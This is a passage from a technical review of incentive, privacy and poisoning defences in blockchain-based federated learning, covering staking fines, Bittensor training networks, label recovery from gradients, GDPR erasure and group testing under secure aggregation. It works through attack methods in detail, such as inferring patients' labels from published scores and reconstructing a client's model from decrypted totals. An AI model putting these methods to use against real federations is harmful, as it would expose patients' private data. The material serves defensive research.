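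When every proposer in a rejected round loses its stake, honest proposers are fined for others' misconduct, and more sensitive voters can make the fines a weaker deterrent. Suppose 20 of a client's 49 fellow clients are malicious. If the client is honest and the system picks it as a proposer, at least one of the other four proposers is malicious 89% of the time. If one bad model were enough for voters to reject the round, the client would lose its stake 89% of the time when honest and every time when cheating. The difference, q − a, would be only 0.11, so deterring a gain of 100 would require putting about 890 at risk. If rejection took three bad models, the client would lose its stake 18% of the time when honest and 54% when cheating, and the amount at risk could fall to about 275.

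Honest clients as a group gained tokens in the simulations, but when many clients were malicious, large stakes also shortened the time honest clients survived. In the X-ray test, with a stake of 32 tokens, two rejected rounds could wipe out a client's starting balance. When only a tenth of clients were malicious, however, penalties came late. In the loan test with a stake of 8, voters did not reject a round until about round 32, probably because one bad model in five rarely lowered the average enough.

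Dong and colleagues argue that rational attackers will vote honestly, because voters in the minority lose their stakes. When every proposer was honest, dishonest voters ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. The main experiments assumed that malicious clients vote honestly, so they never tested bad models together with colluding voters. With 40% of clients malicious, about 18 of the 45 voters would be malicious. If only five of the 27 honest voters mistakenly sided with them, they would win the vote and take the other honest voters' stakes. Penalizing the minority also gives an honest clinic a reason to vote with the expected majority, even if the new model does badly on its own patients.

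### Fining individual clients

*ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) proposes a system that evaluates each client's update separately. A client publishes its model with a zero-knowledge proof of the model's loss on a private test batch that the client committed to beforehand. The system then averages the accepted models, weighting each in proportion to the tokens its client has staked. In the simulations, a failed proof halves a client's stake, and accepted updates gradually increase it.

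In a test with 15 clients, five of them faulty, honest clients' share of the total stake rose from 50% to 85% over 100 rounds. The faulty clients submitted 500 updates designed to pass the basic proof while contributing almost nothing. Additional checks on the updates' size and effect caught 481. In a related test with 30% of clients faulty, accuracy on handwritten digits was about 88% when stakes determined each client's weight and 72% when all clients had equal weight.

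The stake figures don't fit the stated penalty. With 481 rejections, each of the five faulty clients would have had its stake halved about 96 times, and ten halvings leave only about a thousandth of a stake. Since these clients still held 15% of the total at the end, the simulated fines must have been rarer or smaller. The penalty also contradicts the paper's main text, which exempts clients that submit invalid updates, to avoid punishing honest mistakes, and fines only those that wrongly challenge a valid update.

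None of the faulty clients used false labels, and the basic proof would not stop a client that inverted the labels in both its training data and its test batch. Taherpour and Wang also describe a safeguard in which other clients test the model on a small public dataset and challenge it if its loss differs from the stated loss by more than 0.01. This could catch inverted labels, but an honest hospital could also fail the test if its patients were slightly easier or harder to diagnose than those in the public data.

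### Attackers whom fines don't deter

The malicious clients in both simulations keep attacking however much they lose. The results therefore show that fines can remove attackers or reduce their influence, but provide no evidence that fines would make anyone stop attacking.

Attackers may have much more to gain outside the federation than inside it. If a rival company would gain 10,000 from a worse model, each client would have to put more than 13,000 at risk to deter it, even with the good detector in the first example. An honest client would then lose an average of 667 to false accusations. Dong and colleagues assume that malicious clients want to protect their tokens as well as damage the model, but a saboteur with enough money may care only about the damage. The prospect of a fine might still persuade an honest hospital to check its label codes before joining.

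Exclusion is a weak penalty if an attacker can return under a new name. A hospital that breaks its contract may permanently lose access to the shared model, while the owner of an anonymous account loses only the deposit and the cost of opening another. The simulated clients in Dong and colleagues' system all start with 64 tokens and never return after exclusion. If a real system gave every newcomer free tokens, a bankrupt attacker could start again at no cost. Requiring newcomers to buy their tokens would solve this but make it harder for poor clients to join.

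A deposit that is trivial for a drug company may be more than a rural clinic can afford. ZK-HybridFL also gives clients with larger stakes more influence over the model, regardless of the quality of their data. In its test, the five faulty clients began with as much stake as the ten honest ones combined, so each faulty client initially had twice the influence of an honest one on average. Taherpour and Wang's guarantee against collusion holds only if the colluders have less than a third of the stake needed to confirm an update and control less than a third of the committee that checks events. Wealthy attackers could exceed the first limit by buying tokens.

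A federation could help poorer clients by withholding their rewards until training ends instead of requiring a deposit. Each client would then have little to lose at the start, but more after every round of honest work.

### Networks that pay strangers to train language models

Evidence from real payments to strangers comes from open networks, although these rely more on withholding rewards than on taking deposits. Templar developed a payment system called Gauntlet and used it on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own tokens. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how anyone could join a training run without approval. The paper mentions no deposit for the participants who train, but the validators who score them must post a stake.

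In each round, a validator picks a few participants and measures how much each one's update reduces the model's loss on random text. It also assigns every participant a separate portion of text to train on. If an update does not improve the model more on the assigned text than on other text, the participant may have copied someone else's update or submitted the same one from several accounts. The penalty for missing a deadline or using an outdated model is graded. Each failure reduces part of the score by 25%, so five in a row would leave about 24% of that part.

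Gauntlet pays participants in proportion to the square of their scores, to discourage them from splitting hardware between accounts. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, one account with ten processors would earn 100 units, while ten accounts with one processor each would earn ten units in total. Lidin and colleagues used the system to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They acknowledge that it can miss malicious behaviour, and that a single bad update can do damage before the sender's score falls.

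In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet to train a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters. At least 70 participants contributed, and the finished model did about as well as Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B on several standard tests. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the system used 16.9 of those updates. The other participants may have been honest, because the system accepted at most 20 updates per round and also rejected weak ones. Participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so the network excluded most people even though it required no deposit or approval.

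These runs show that strangers can train a useful model together when a validator can measure their work. The training data were public web text, which the validator could also use for its tests. Hospitals' labels are private, so a validator would need a clean and representative root set to run such tests. Neither paper reports how often Gauntlet wrongly penalised honest participants, so q and a remain unknown for the largest real test of such payments.

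Payment rules can also encourage the wrong behaviour. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Bittensor competition that paid only the winner, which led participants to hoard their models. IOTA instead pays participants in proportion to their work. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from across Bittensor and found that a participant's stake strongly predicted its earnings, while performance had only a weak effect. If good work hardly raises a participant's pay, the threat of losing that pay does little to deter bad work.

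Participants also depend on whoever controls the payments. Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, has since left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of suspending payments to the company's projects. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, a single foundation runs the computers that validate the blockchain, and only a small group can upgrade it. Steeves has published a plan to decentralise the network fully by around December 2027. Until then, anyone who locks up tokens there has to trust the group that controls upgrades not to change the rules.

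## Does a shared ledger expose what federated learning keeps private?

A ledger can expose private information because it shows clients' submissions to more people and keeps them indefinitely. Hashes of large files reveal little about the training data, but published updates and exact test scores can each reveal a client's labels.

### What goes on the ledger

Ledger-based systems differ greatly in what they publish. AuditFL records hashes, scores and payments on the ledger and keeps the models elsewhere. *When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a more open design, in which each client broadcasts its trained model to all the others and the ledger records how much data each client has and how long its training took.

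| Ledger entry | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|
| Account identifier | Which rounds a client joined, and who it is if someone links the account to a name |
| Hash of an update | Whether a file the reader already has is the one the client sent |
| Hash of one label or record | The contents, if the reader can try every likely value |
| Dataset size or training time | Roughly how many patients or customers the client has |
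| Test score | How well a model fits the client's private data, and sometimes the client's labels |
| Distance from the global model | Whether the client's data are unusual |
| Payment, fine or accusation | How the system judged the client |
| Update or model | Labels, and sometimes details of individual examples |

Training time can reveal dataset size. In the formula Ma and colleagues use, training time equals the number of examples times the computation per example, divided by processor speed. If a hospital with 1,000 patients trains in 10 seconds, one that takes 20 seconds on the same hardware has about 2,000 patients.

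A hash hides a large update because nobody can guess all its numbers exactly, but a single label is easy to guess. If a clinic prepares for an audit by publishing a plain hash of each patient's label, anyone can hash 0 and 1 and see which matches. The clinic can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each label before hashing.

### How an update reveals its labels

The output layer, which helps a server detect false labels, also reveals true ones. After one training step on n examples, the server can work out the gradient for the layer's constant term for class c:

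g(c) = (1/n) · (Σᵢ pᵢ(c) − n_c)

Here n_c is the number of examples the client labelled c, and pᵢ(c) is again the model's probability of class c for example i. The gradient can be negative only if the client has at least one example of that class. If an untrained model gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C, the server can calculate the exact number:

n_c = n · (1/C − g(c))

For example, if a clinic has 100 patients and its gradient for "diabetic" is +0.2, the clinic has labelled 100 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 30 of them diabetic.

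Perifanis and Pavlidis tested label recovery on their trained sketch model, where the calculation is harder. One client took one training step on five sketches, one each of a line, circle, square, triangle and star. Choosing the five classes with the lowest gradients identified four of the five labels. This method missed the line because the model had misclassified the client's triangle as a line, which pushed the gradient for lines slightly above zero.

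They recovered all five labels by also giving a little weight to how strongly the update changed each class's other output weights. The method worked only when the weight given to this signal was between about 0.0008 and 0.019, and they tested it on a single client. They also tried to reconstruct the drawings but got typical shapes, which had larger pixel errors than a blank canvas. Only the last layer was trained, so the update contained little information about individual strokes. Updates to a whole network can reveal much more.

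In a second test, the server received only the average of several clients' updates and estimated how many labels of each class the clients held in total. The last column shows the accuracy of guessing that the labels are spread evenly over all ten classes.

| Clients averaged | Labels counted correctly | Even guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

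With five or more clients, the attack did worse than the even guess, but it still revealed something about which classes were missing. No client held T-shirts or donuts, and in every test with two or more clients the attack correctly assigned no labels to either class.

A better attack might also recover more, because this one compared the average update with updates from typical public sketches, while the clients' sketches were difficult for the model. If the model is untrained and each client takes one step, the formula above gives the exact combined label counts for any number of clients, though averaging still hides which client holds which labels.

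In an ordinary federation, only the server can try these attacks on individual updates. If a ledger publishes the updates, anyone who can read it can try them too, even years later with better methods.

### The scores that BlockFLow leaves exposed

BlockFLow's clients add noise to their models and encrypt them before sharing them. Clients also score one another's models, but Mugunthan and colleagues don't describe adding noise to these scores. Once clients reveal the scores, anyone can read them on Ethereum.

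The noise on the models doesn't protect the marks. Differential privacy covers anything calculated from a noised model alone, but a mark also depends on the judge's private records. Once a client publishes exact marks, it is no longer true that the other clients can't infer anything about it even if they all collude, as Mugunthan and colleagues claim.

A malicious client could exploit this by submitting a model that diagnoses everyone as diabetic. The model's accuracy at each clinic equals the proportion of patients labelled diabetic, so an accuracy of 0.30 means 30%. Scoring by F1 instead would also reveal the proportion, because the model's F1 is 2p/(1 + p) when a proportion p of patients is labelled diabetic. An F1 of 0.46, for example, means that p is about 30%. The attacker would be paid less for submitting a bad model but would learn the proportion at every clinic.

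The same approach could target one person. Suppose only one patient in the region has a rare diagnosis code. The attacker submits two models in different rounds that give different answers only for people with that code. If a clinic with 650 patients gives the two models accuracy marks that differ by 1/650, the patient is in its data, and the answer from the model with the higher mark matches the clinic's label for that patient.

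### What it would cost to add noise to the scores

Clients could close this gap by adding noise to their marks as well. One record can change an accuracy score by at most 1/d, where d is the number of records. The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale

k / (d · ε)

where k is the number of marks that share the privacy budget ε. The average size of the noise equals its scale.

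In BlockFLow's tests on census data with 50 clients, each client had about 650 records, and epsilon was 0.01. Protecting one mark with that epsilon would require a noise scale of 1/(650 × 0.01) = 0.15. But each client gives 50 marks per round, including one for its own model, and all of them depend on the same records. Splitting epsilon equally among the marks would leave 0.0002 for each and raise the noise scale to 7.7.

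| Records per client | Marks sharing the budget | Total epsilon | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 650 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 650 | 50 | 0.01 | 7.7 |
| 650 | 500 (ten rounds) | 0.01 | 77 |
| 650 | 50 | 1 | 0.077 |
| 65,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.077 |

Marks range only from 0 to 1, so noise of 7.7 makes them useless. If clients replaced out-of-range marks with the nearest limit, about 94% of the marks for a model that deserved 0.80 would be 0 or 1.

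Suppose the federation instead allowed an epsilon of 0.01 per mark, or 0.5 per round. If every model deserved 0.80, the median of 50 marks would typically be off by only about 0.02. But BlockFLow also scores each client by its least accurate mark. An honest client would have a 62% chance of giving at least one mark that was more than 0.5 too low, and one such mark would reduce its score to roughly zero. The federation would therefore need a different way to reward honest judging.

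F1, which the experiments used, is even harder to protect. If a client has only one positive case, changing that record can move F1 from 1 to 0. Covering this worst case with an epsilon of 0.01 would require a noise scale of 100 for a single mark, however many records the client had. Less strict forms of differential privacy need less noise when there are many marks, but they allow a small chance that the guarantee fails.

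### How FLEDGE checks encrypted models

A system can avoid peer marks altogether by checking models while they are encrypted. Castillo, Rieger and colleagues (2023), in *FLEDGE*, used homomorphic encryption, which allows a program to add and multiply numbers without decrypting them. Two smart contracts share the work. The Gateway holds the encrypted models, and the Defender holds the decryption key. A round has five steps:

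1. Each client trains its model and adds the same random number, the offset, to every weight. It then encrypts the model in chunks and sends it to the Gateway with the encrypted offset.
2. The Gateway stores the model outside the ledger. It records the client's identifier and encrypted offset on the ledger.
3. The Gateway calculates the sums needed to compare each model with the previous global model, and the Defender decrypts these sums. The resulting cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, goes on the ledger.
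4. The Defender looks for gaps between groups of distances and keeps the group closest to the global model. It records which clients it considers honest and which malicious, and their rewards.
5. The Gateway adds up the accepted models while they are still encrypted. The Defender decrypts the total and removes the offsets. The Gateway then publishes the new global model on the ledger in both readable and encrypted form.

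Clients judged malicious receive nothing for that round, and the others share the rewards equally. When half the clients are malicious and the Defender catches all of them, each honest client receives twice what it would if every client were paid.

Castillo and colleagues tested the system mainly against backdoors, with half the clients malicious. In the attack below, those clients also kept their models close to the global model to avoid detection.

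| Task | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, FLEDGE | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 0.4% | 87.7% | 98.3% |
| Clothing | 100% | 2.4% | 69.3% | 90.6% |
| Photographs | 100% | 0% | 66.1% | 83.8% |
| Next-word prediction | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.7% |

An untargeted attack lowered accuracy on photographs to 28.9% without a defence, but accuracy was 83.0% with FLEDGE. FoolsGold, an older defence, stopped the backdoor almost as well as FLEDGE in all four tasks. The main tests didn't include clients that inverted all their labels or assigned them at random.

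Encryption slowed training, but not prohibitively for small models. With 50 clients, a round took about 16 seconds for digits and 77 seconds for photographs, for which the model had about 234,000 parameters.

### Weaknesses in FLEDGE's distances

The offsets meant to protect privacy can distort the cosine distances between models, because adding the same number to every weight of two models changes the angle between them. For example, the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. Adding 10 to every weight gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), and the distance falls to 0.0045.

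Each client chooses its own offset, which can be up to 100 times the standard deviation of its weights. Under the published formula, a malicious client could choose a large offset to make its model look close to the global one, while an honest client with a small offset could look suspicious. None of the attacks in the main experiments used this method. The Defender can decrypt the offsets, so it could correct the distances or require all clients to use offsets of the same size.

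Correct distances would still reveal something about the clients. A hospital with unusual patients may be further from the global model in every round, and everyone with access to the ledger could see this. If the Defender placed that hospital in the wrong group, the ledger would also permanently record it as malicious.

### Can the two contracts keep a model secret?

FLEDGE's privacy depends on nobody controlling both contracts, because anyone who did would have both the encrypted models and the key to decrypt them. Castillo and colleagues ran their test network within one organisation, which is reasonable for measuring speed, but a real federation would need two independent operators that the clients trusted not to collude.

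Even acting alone, a dishonest Gateway might be able to read a client's model. If it asks the Defender to decrypt one model as though it were a total, the Defender subtracts all the clients' offsets and divides by the number of clients. The result is still the original model, shifted by one constant and divided by a known number, although Castillo and colleagues argue that these steps hide it.

Suppose one of three clients has weights 0.20, −0.10 and 0.50. If the combined shift is −4, the Gateway receives −1.267, −1.367 and −1.167, which it multiplies by three to get −3.80, −4.10 and −3.50. It can then add the same amount to each number so that their average matches that of the public global model, whose weights are, say, 0.19, −0.08 and 0.48. This gives 0.197, −0.103 and 0.497, which is almost exactly the client's model. The Gateway's ability to do this follows from the published algorithm,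 but Castillo and colleagues did not test it.

When the Gateway has received only one model, the Defender refuses to decrypt it and cuts the Gateway's reward. The penalty is small. By the tenth training session, a third recorded attempt would reduce the Gateway's share of the session's rewards from at most 10% to 7.4%.

Castillo and colleagues also consider limited collusion, in which the attacker controls the Gateway and can see the decrypted chunks of one model with the offset removed. The chunks arrive in random order, so the researchers put the chance of reassembling m chunks correctly at 1/m!, or one in 479 million for the digit model's 12 chunks.

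That calculation assumes the attacker guesses blindly, but a computer could try all 479 million arrangements. The attacker might not need to, because the previous global model is public and one round of training usually changes a pretrained model only slightly. Comparing each of the 12 chunks with each part of the global model could reveal the order in 144 comparisons. The Gateway also sends the chunks to the Defender, so an attacker who controls it may already know the order. No experiment in the paper tested these shortcuts.

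### When ledger entries count as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, explains how this right applies to ledgers in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (final version, 7 July 2026).

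The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so a hospital's account identifier is not normally personal data, but a phone user's can be. The EDPB treats an identifier as personal data if someone could identify a person from it by means reasonably likely to be used. After public consultation, the EDPB (2026) added that event logs and smart-contract storage can also count as personal data. A phone user's published marks, fines and accusations could therefore be personal data even if the ledger never names the user.

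Hashed or encrypted personal data is still personal data. The European Data Protection Board says a plain hash generally does not protect it well enough on a public ledger. The board prefers a cryptographic commitment, or a hash calculated with a secret key or long salt.

It is less clear when an update counts as personal data. An update from one person's phone relates to that person, and a link to their account could make them identifiable. A hospital's update combines many patients, so the answer depends on whether anyone could learn something about an individual from it. Exact label counts for 10,000 patients might identify nobody, but for a clinic with one patient they would reveal that patient's diagnosis.

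Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) summarises three tests from the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation. Data may be anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to another record about that person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. If the data fails a test, the organisation has to investigate further, but the data is not automatically personal. An attack that recovers labels would make the third test harder to pass.

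Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) explains that coded clinical data may be personal for a hospital that holds the list of patients' names, but anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. However, Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) notes an exception for recipients that process data on another organisation's instructions. Under the draft guidelines, a coordinator working for a hospital would have to treat a model update as personal data whenever the hospital did.

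### Erasing an entry that nobody can delete

The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. If a federation can't delete personal data from its ledger, it has to be able to make the data anonymous. If it didn't plan for this, it may have to delete the whole ledger. During the consultation, some respondents argued that a ledger's permanence should override the GDPR, or that decentralised ledgers should be exempt. The EDPB rejected both arguments.

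Federations have three main ways to prepare for erasure, which they can combine:

| Method | How erasure works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep files outside the ledger and record only a keyed hash or commitment | Delete the file and the secret value | Copies of the file may survive |
| Restrict the ledger to approved members | Members agree to change or delete their copies | Every member has to cooperate |
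| Encrypt entries on the ledger | Delete every copy of the key | Someone may keep the key or break the encryption later |

Data stored outside the ledger can be erased only if someone controls all the copies. BlockFLow keeps its models on IPFS, where anyone can host a copy, and encrypts them with keys derived from the sender's and receiver's Ethereum accounts. Making a model unreadable would therefore mean deleting the account keys of its sender and every receiver, the same keys they use to access their money. Someone who stole a client's account key years later could decrypt any surviving copies of the models that client sent or received.

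A restricted ledger limits who can read the entries and makes it clearer who is responsible for them. The EDPB tells organisations to prefer one unless their purpose requires public access. A hospital federation rarely needs the public to read its records. AuditFL's open membership would be harder to justify under this guidance if the participants included individuals.

Commitments can protect data better than encryption in the long term. The EDPB warns that even state-of-the-art encryption will eventually become outdated if the ledger lasts indefinitely. A perfectly hiding commitment, such as c = m·G + o·H in the verifiable aggregation protocol described earlier, does not become outdated in this way, because for any c, every possible value of m has a matching o. Once the client has deleted m and o, nobody can work out which value was the real one, even with unlimited computing power.

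None of these methods removes a patient's influence from a model that has already been trained, and some suit disputes about fines better than others. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, and the EDPB says a later ledger entry that cancels an earlier one can sometimes be enough. A phone user wrongly recorded as malicious might want the accusation made anonymous instead. If an automatic fine affects a person seriously enough to fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, that person must be able to contest it and ask for human review, even after the contract has taken the money.

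Erasure also destroys evidence, because after a hospital deletes an update and its secret value, an auditor can no longer check what the hospital sent or whether the coordinator scored it fairly. A federation could keep the files until the deadline for appeals and then delete them, but an attack discovered later would be much harder to trace. An ordinary signed log allows the same arrangement without a permanent entry, and the EDPB recommends considering other tools when a ledger's strong protection against changes isn't necessary.

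## Can false labels be found when individual updates are encrypted?

A server can find some clients that train on false labels without reading individual updates, but only if it learns more than the total of all updates. It can look at totals for small groups, ask clients to prove facts about their updates, or share the work with other servers. These methods catch clients that falsify all their labels much more easily than clients that falsify a few, and they wrongly flag some honest clients whose updates are unusual.

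### How masks hide an update

Suppose clinics A, B and C have updates of 0.8, 1.0 and −1.2 for a single weight, and C has inverted its labels. Under secure aggregation, each pair of clinics agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one clinic adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 5, A and C on −2, and B and C on 3.

| Clinic | Update | Masks | Number sent |
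|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +5 − 2 | 3.8 |
| B | 1.0 | −5 + 3 | −1.0 |
| C | −1.2 | +2 − 3 | −2.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The server gets the correct total but can't tell which clinic sent the −1.2. If A and C swapped updates, a different set of masks could produce the same three messages. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so each message looks completely random.

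FedAvg still works when individual updates are encrypted because it needs only their sum. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum don't work because they need the individual updates, as do detectors that cluster clients' output layers or compare each update with a root set. The server can still test the combined model, but it can't tell from a bad result which client is responsible.

If a client loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another pieces of the secrets behind their masks in advance, so that if enough clients remain, they can help the server remove the leftover masks. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) describes a related danger when a server adds up clients' updates in separate groups. If all but one member of a group drop out, the server can see parts of the remaining client's update.

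### Testing overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapts group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples. The server assigns clients to overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each one. It then tests each group's combined model and works out which clients best explain the failures.

Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó (2025), in *Detect & Score*, illustrate this with five clients in three groups. If one client is malicious and every test is accurate, the pattern of failures identifies it:

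| Malicious client | Group 1 (A, C, D) | Group 2 (B, D, E) | Group 3 (A, D, E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| B | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| C | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| D | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| E | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Mistakes can shift the blame to an honest client. If E is malicious but group 3 wrongly passes, the pattern of results points to B. If A and B are both malicious, all three groups fail, and a server that assumes attackers are rare would blame D and clear A and B.

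The server can also learn more by combining group totals. Subtracting group 3's total from group 1's leaves C's update minus E's, so the server learns the exact difference between two clients' updates even though every group has three members. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the protection equals that of secure aggregation with r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients left in any combination of the group totals, which is 2 in this example.

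The FedGT experiments used 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four, arranged so that r was also 4. The server ran the group tests once, early in training, using 100 clean examples. It clustered the groups by their output weights and by how well their models recognised the attacked class, and treated the best-performing cluster as clean. One version of FedGT then removed as many clients as it estimated were malicious, while the other removed every client whose probability of being malicious was above a threshold.

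The next table shows results with five malicious clients, which relabelled horses as deer in photographs and melanomas as moles in skin images. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that the model classifies correctly, averaged across classes. The geometric median is a robust average that also works with secure aggregation.

| Method | Horses classified as deer | Accuracy, photographs | Melanomas classified as moles | Balanced accuracy, skin images |
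|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.4% | 78.1% | 38.7% | 60.3% |
| Geometric median | 25.2% | 79.7% | 38.5% | 61.7% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6% | 79.5% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% | 17.7% | 54.9% |
| Attackers known and removed | 3.7% | 80.5% | 20.0% | 61.0% |

The threshold version nearly eliminated the attack's effect on photographs. On skin images, where clients' data differed, it lowered balanced accuracy by more than five points compared with no defence. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute this to removing too many clients. Even without an attack, the defence reduced balanced accuracy from 63.3% to 60.7%. When malicious clients flipped the labels of one class, about a fifth of the group tests on skin images were wrong, partly because some honest clients had unusual data that made their groups' models worse.

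The group tests roughly doubled communication in the round that used them, while the geometric median needs about three times the normal amount in every round.

Larger groups of clients protect privacy better but make false labels harder to detect. In a two-class logistic regression on similar data, one client who inverts labels in a group of four halves the weights of the averaged model. A patient's predicted probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, but the boundary between the diagnoses doesn't move, so an accuracy test could miss the inverted labels. A loss test would show an increase from 0.11 to 0.29 for a correctly labelled patient, but in a group of 15 the loss would rise only to 0.14.

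### Comparing groups over many rounds

When the clients are phones, a different group already takes part in each round. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, showed that the server can rank clients by comparing how much each round improves the model. If a round improves the model more than the previous one did, its clients gain a point and those in the previous round lose one. If a round makes the model worse, its clients lose a point. For example, if four rounds change accuracy by 5, 2, 3 and −1 points, a client that took part only in rounds 2 and 4 would score −2.

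Pejó and colleagues tested this on clients whose share of randomised labels ranged from 100% to none. After 100 rounds, the ranking was better than chance in all 12 settings, but it was less accurate with more clients. They consider the ranking a privacy leak because secure aggregation is supposed to hide such differences. One remedy is to have every client take part in every round, as hospitals usually do, so that the server has no different groups to compare.

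*Detect & Score* makes the comparison possible again for institutions by applying it to FedGT's groups, within a round and between neighbouring rounds. The experiments had 15 clients and 20 rounds, and malicious clients shifted every label by one class. The scores below are from runs with five malicious clients. An F1 of 1 means that the method flagged all five and no other clients.

| Method | Photographs, similar data | Photographs, uneven data | Skin images |
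|---|---|---|---|
| Combined method | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| FedGT, all rounds | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| FedGT, best single round | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Cosine of individual updates | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

Repeated tests help, and the combined method works much better on uneven data than FedGT. It even beats a method with access to every individual update, although that method is a simple cosine comparison and not the strongest available detector. With only one malicious client and uneven photograph data, the combined method's F1 averaged 0.72 and varied widely between runs, so fining a client based on the result would be risky.

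Using new groups each round weakens privacy. Suppose the server sees the totals for clinics A and B, then B and C, then A and C. If their updates stay at 0.8, 1.0 and −1.2, the totals are 1.8, −0.2 and −0.4, and the server can calculate A's update:

(1.8 − 0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.8

Clients' models change less between rounds as training converges, so this calculation becomes more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that protection may weaken across rounds and leave the design of safer groups to future work.

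### Proving that an update is small enough

Clients can instead keep their updates secret and each prove that theirs satisfies a rule. *No Vandalism* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that RoFL's rule limits how far a client's model can move from the previous global model. According to *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), EIFFeL can turn an existing check such as FLTrust's into a calculation on hidden updates and add up only the updates that pass.

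A size limit stops enormous crafted updates, but an update trained on inverted labels can be an ordinary size. Suppose a clinic's patients all have the same readings and 90% of them have diabetes. An untrained model gives each patient a 0.5 probability of having it. The average difference between label and prediction is +0.4 with the true labels and −0.4 with inverted ones, so the two updates have the same length and point in opposite directions.

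The gap grows as the model learns. When the model predicts 0.7, the average differences are +0.2 and −0.6, and a well-chosen limit could catch the inverted update. But a client has to know the limit to prove that its update is within it, so an attacker can scale its update down until it passes. The limit could also reject an honest update from a hospital with unusual patients.

### Proving that an update points the right way

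*No Vandalism* adds a check on the update's direction that needs no clean data. The client publishes a commitment to each number in its update, and anyone can combine these into a commitment to the dot product of the update and the previous global model. The client then proves, for each layer, that this hidden product isn't negative.

Logistic regression shows which labels would fail. If one training step changes the weights w by δ, then, apart from the learning rate,

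w · δ = average of (yᵢ − pᵢ) · (w · xᵢ)

where yᵢ is the client's label for patient i, pᵢ the model's prediction and xᵢ the patient's features. For the clinic above, the products are:

| Client's labels | Share labelled diabetic | Model predicts 0.5 | Model predicts 0.7 | Model predicts 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 0 | +0.17 | 0 |
| A few flipped to healthy | 80% | 0 | +0.08 | −0.22 |
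| Random | 50% | 0 | −0.17 | −0.88 |
| Inverted | 10% | 0 | −0.51 | −1.76 |

At the start of training, the check can't tell these clients apart. Partway through, it rejects the clients with random or inverted labels but accepts the one that flips a few. Once the model predicts the correct 0.9, honest clients are exactly at the threshold of zero, so chance differences between patients would push many of them below it.

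Xing and colleagues relax the rule by counting how many layers of each update pass and keeping the clients with the highest counts. In their tests on photographs, three of the 30 clients were malicious, but the server kept only 12 clients (40%), so it discarded at least 15 honest ones in each round.

In those tests, the attackers mislabelled rare images and scaled their updates to fit the size limit. RoFL's limits filtered out none of the malicious updates. Checking both size and direction kept the attack's success low without reducing overall accuracy, and worked well when up to 20% of clients were malicious. The tests didn't cover clients that inverted all their labels.

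The proofs are expensive. With 30 clients, a round took:

| Model parameters | Computation | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 2 minutes | 47 MB |
| 62,000 | 4.6 minutes | 127 MB |
| 272,000 | 22 minutes | 557 MB |

The time and data needed per round both grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At the same rate, a model with a million parameters would need about 80 minutes and 2 GB.

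### When every client uses the same mask

In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2024), clients prove that their models are close, in distance and direction, to one the server trained on clean data. All clients hide their models by adding the same random vector, which they keep secret from the server.

The server can remove a shared mask by subtracting one masked model from another, although Nie and colleagues argue that it can't infer anything useful from the masked models. If two clients have weights of 0.8 and −1.2 and the mask is 5, the server receives 5.8 and 3.8 and learns that the weights differ by 2. It could use such differences to cluster clients or run Krum without any proofs. Any one client could expose everyone's model by telling the server the mask, although the design assumes that none will.

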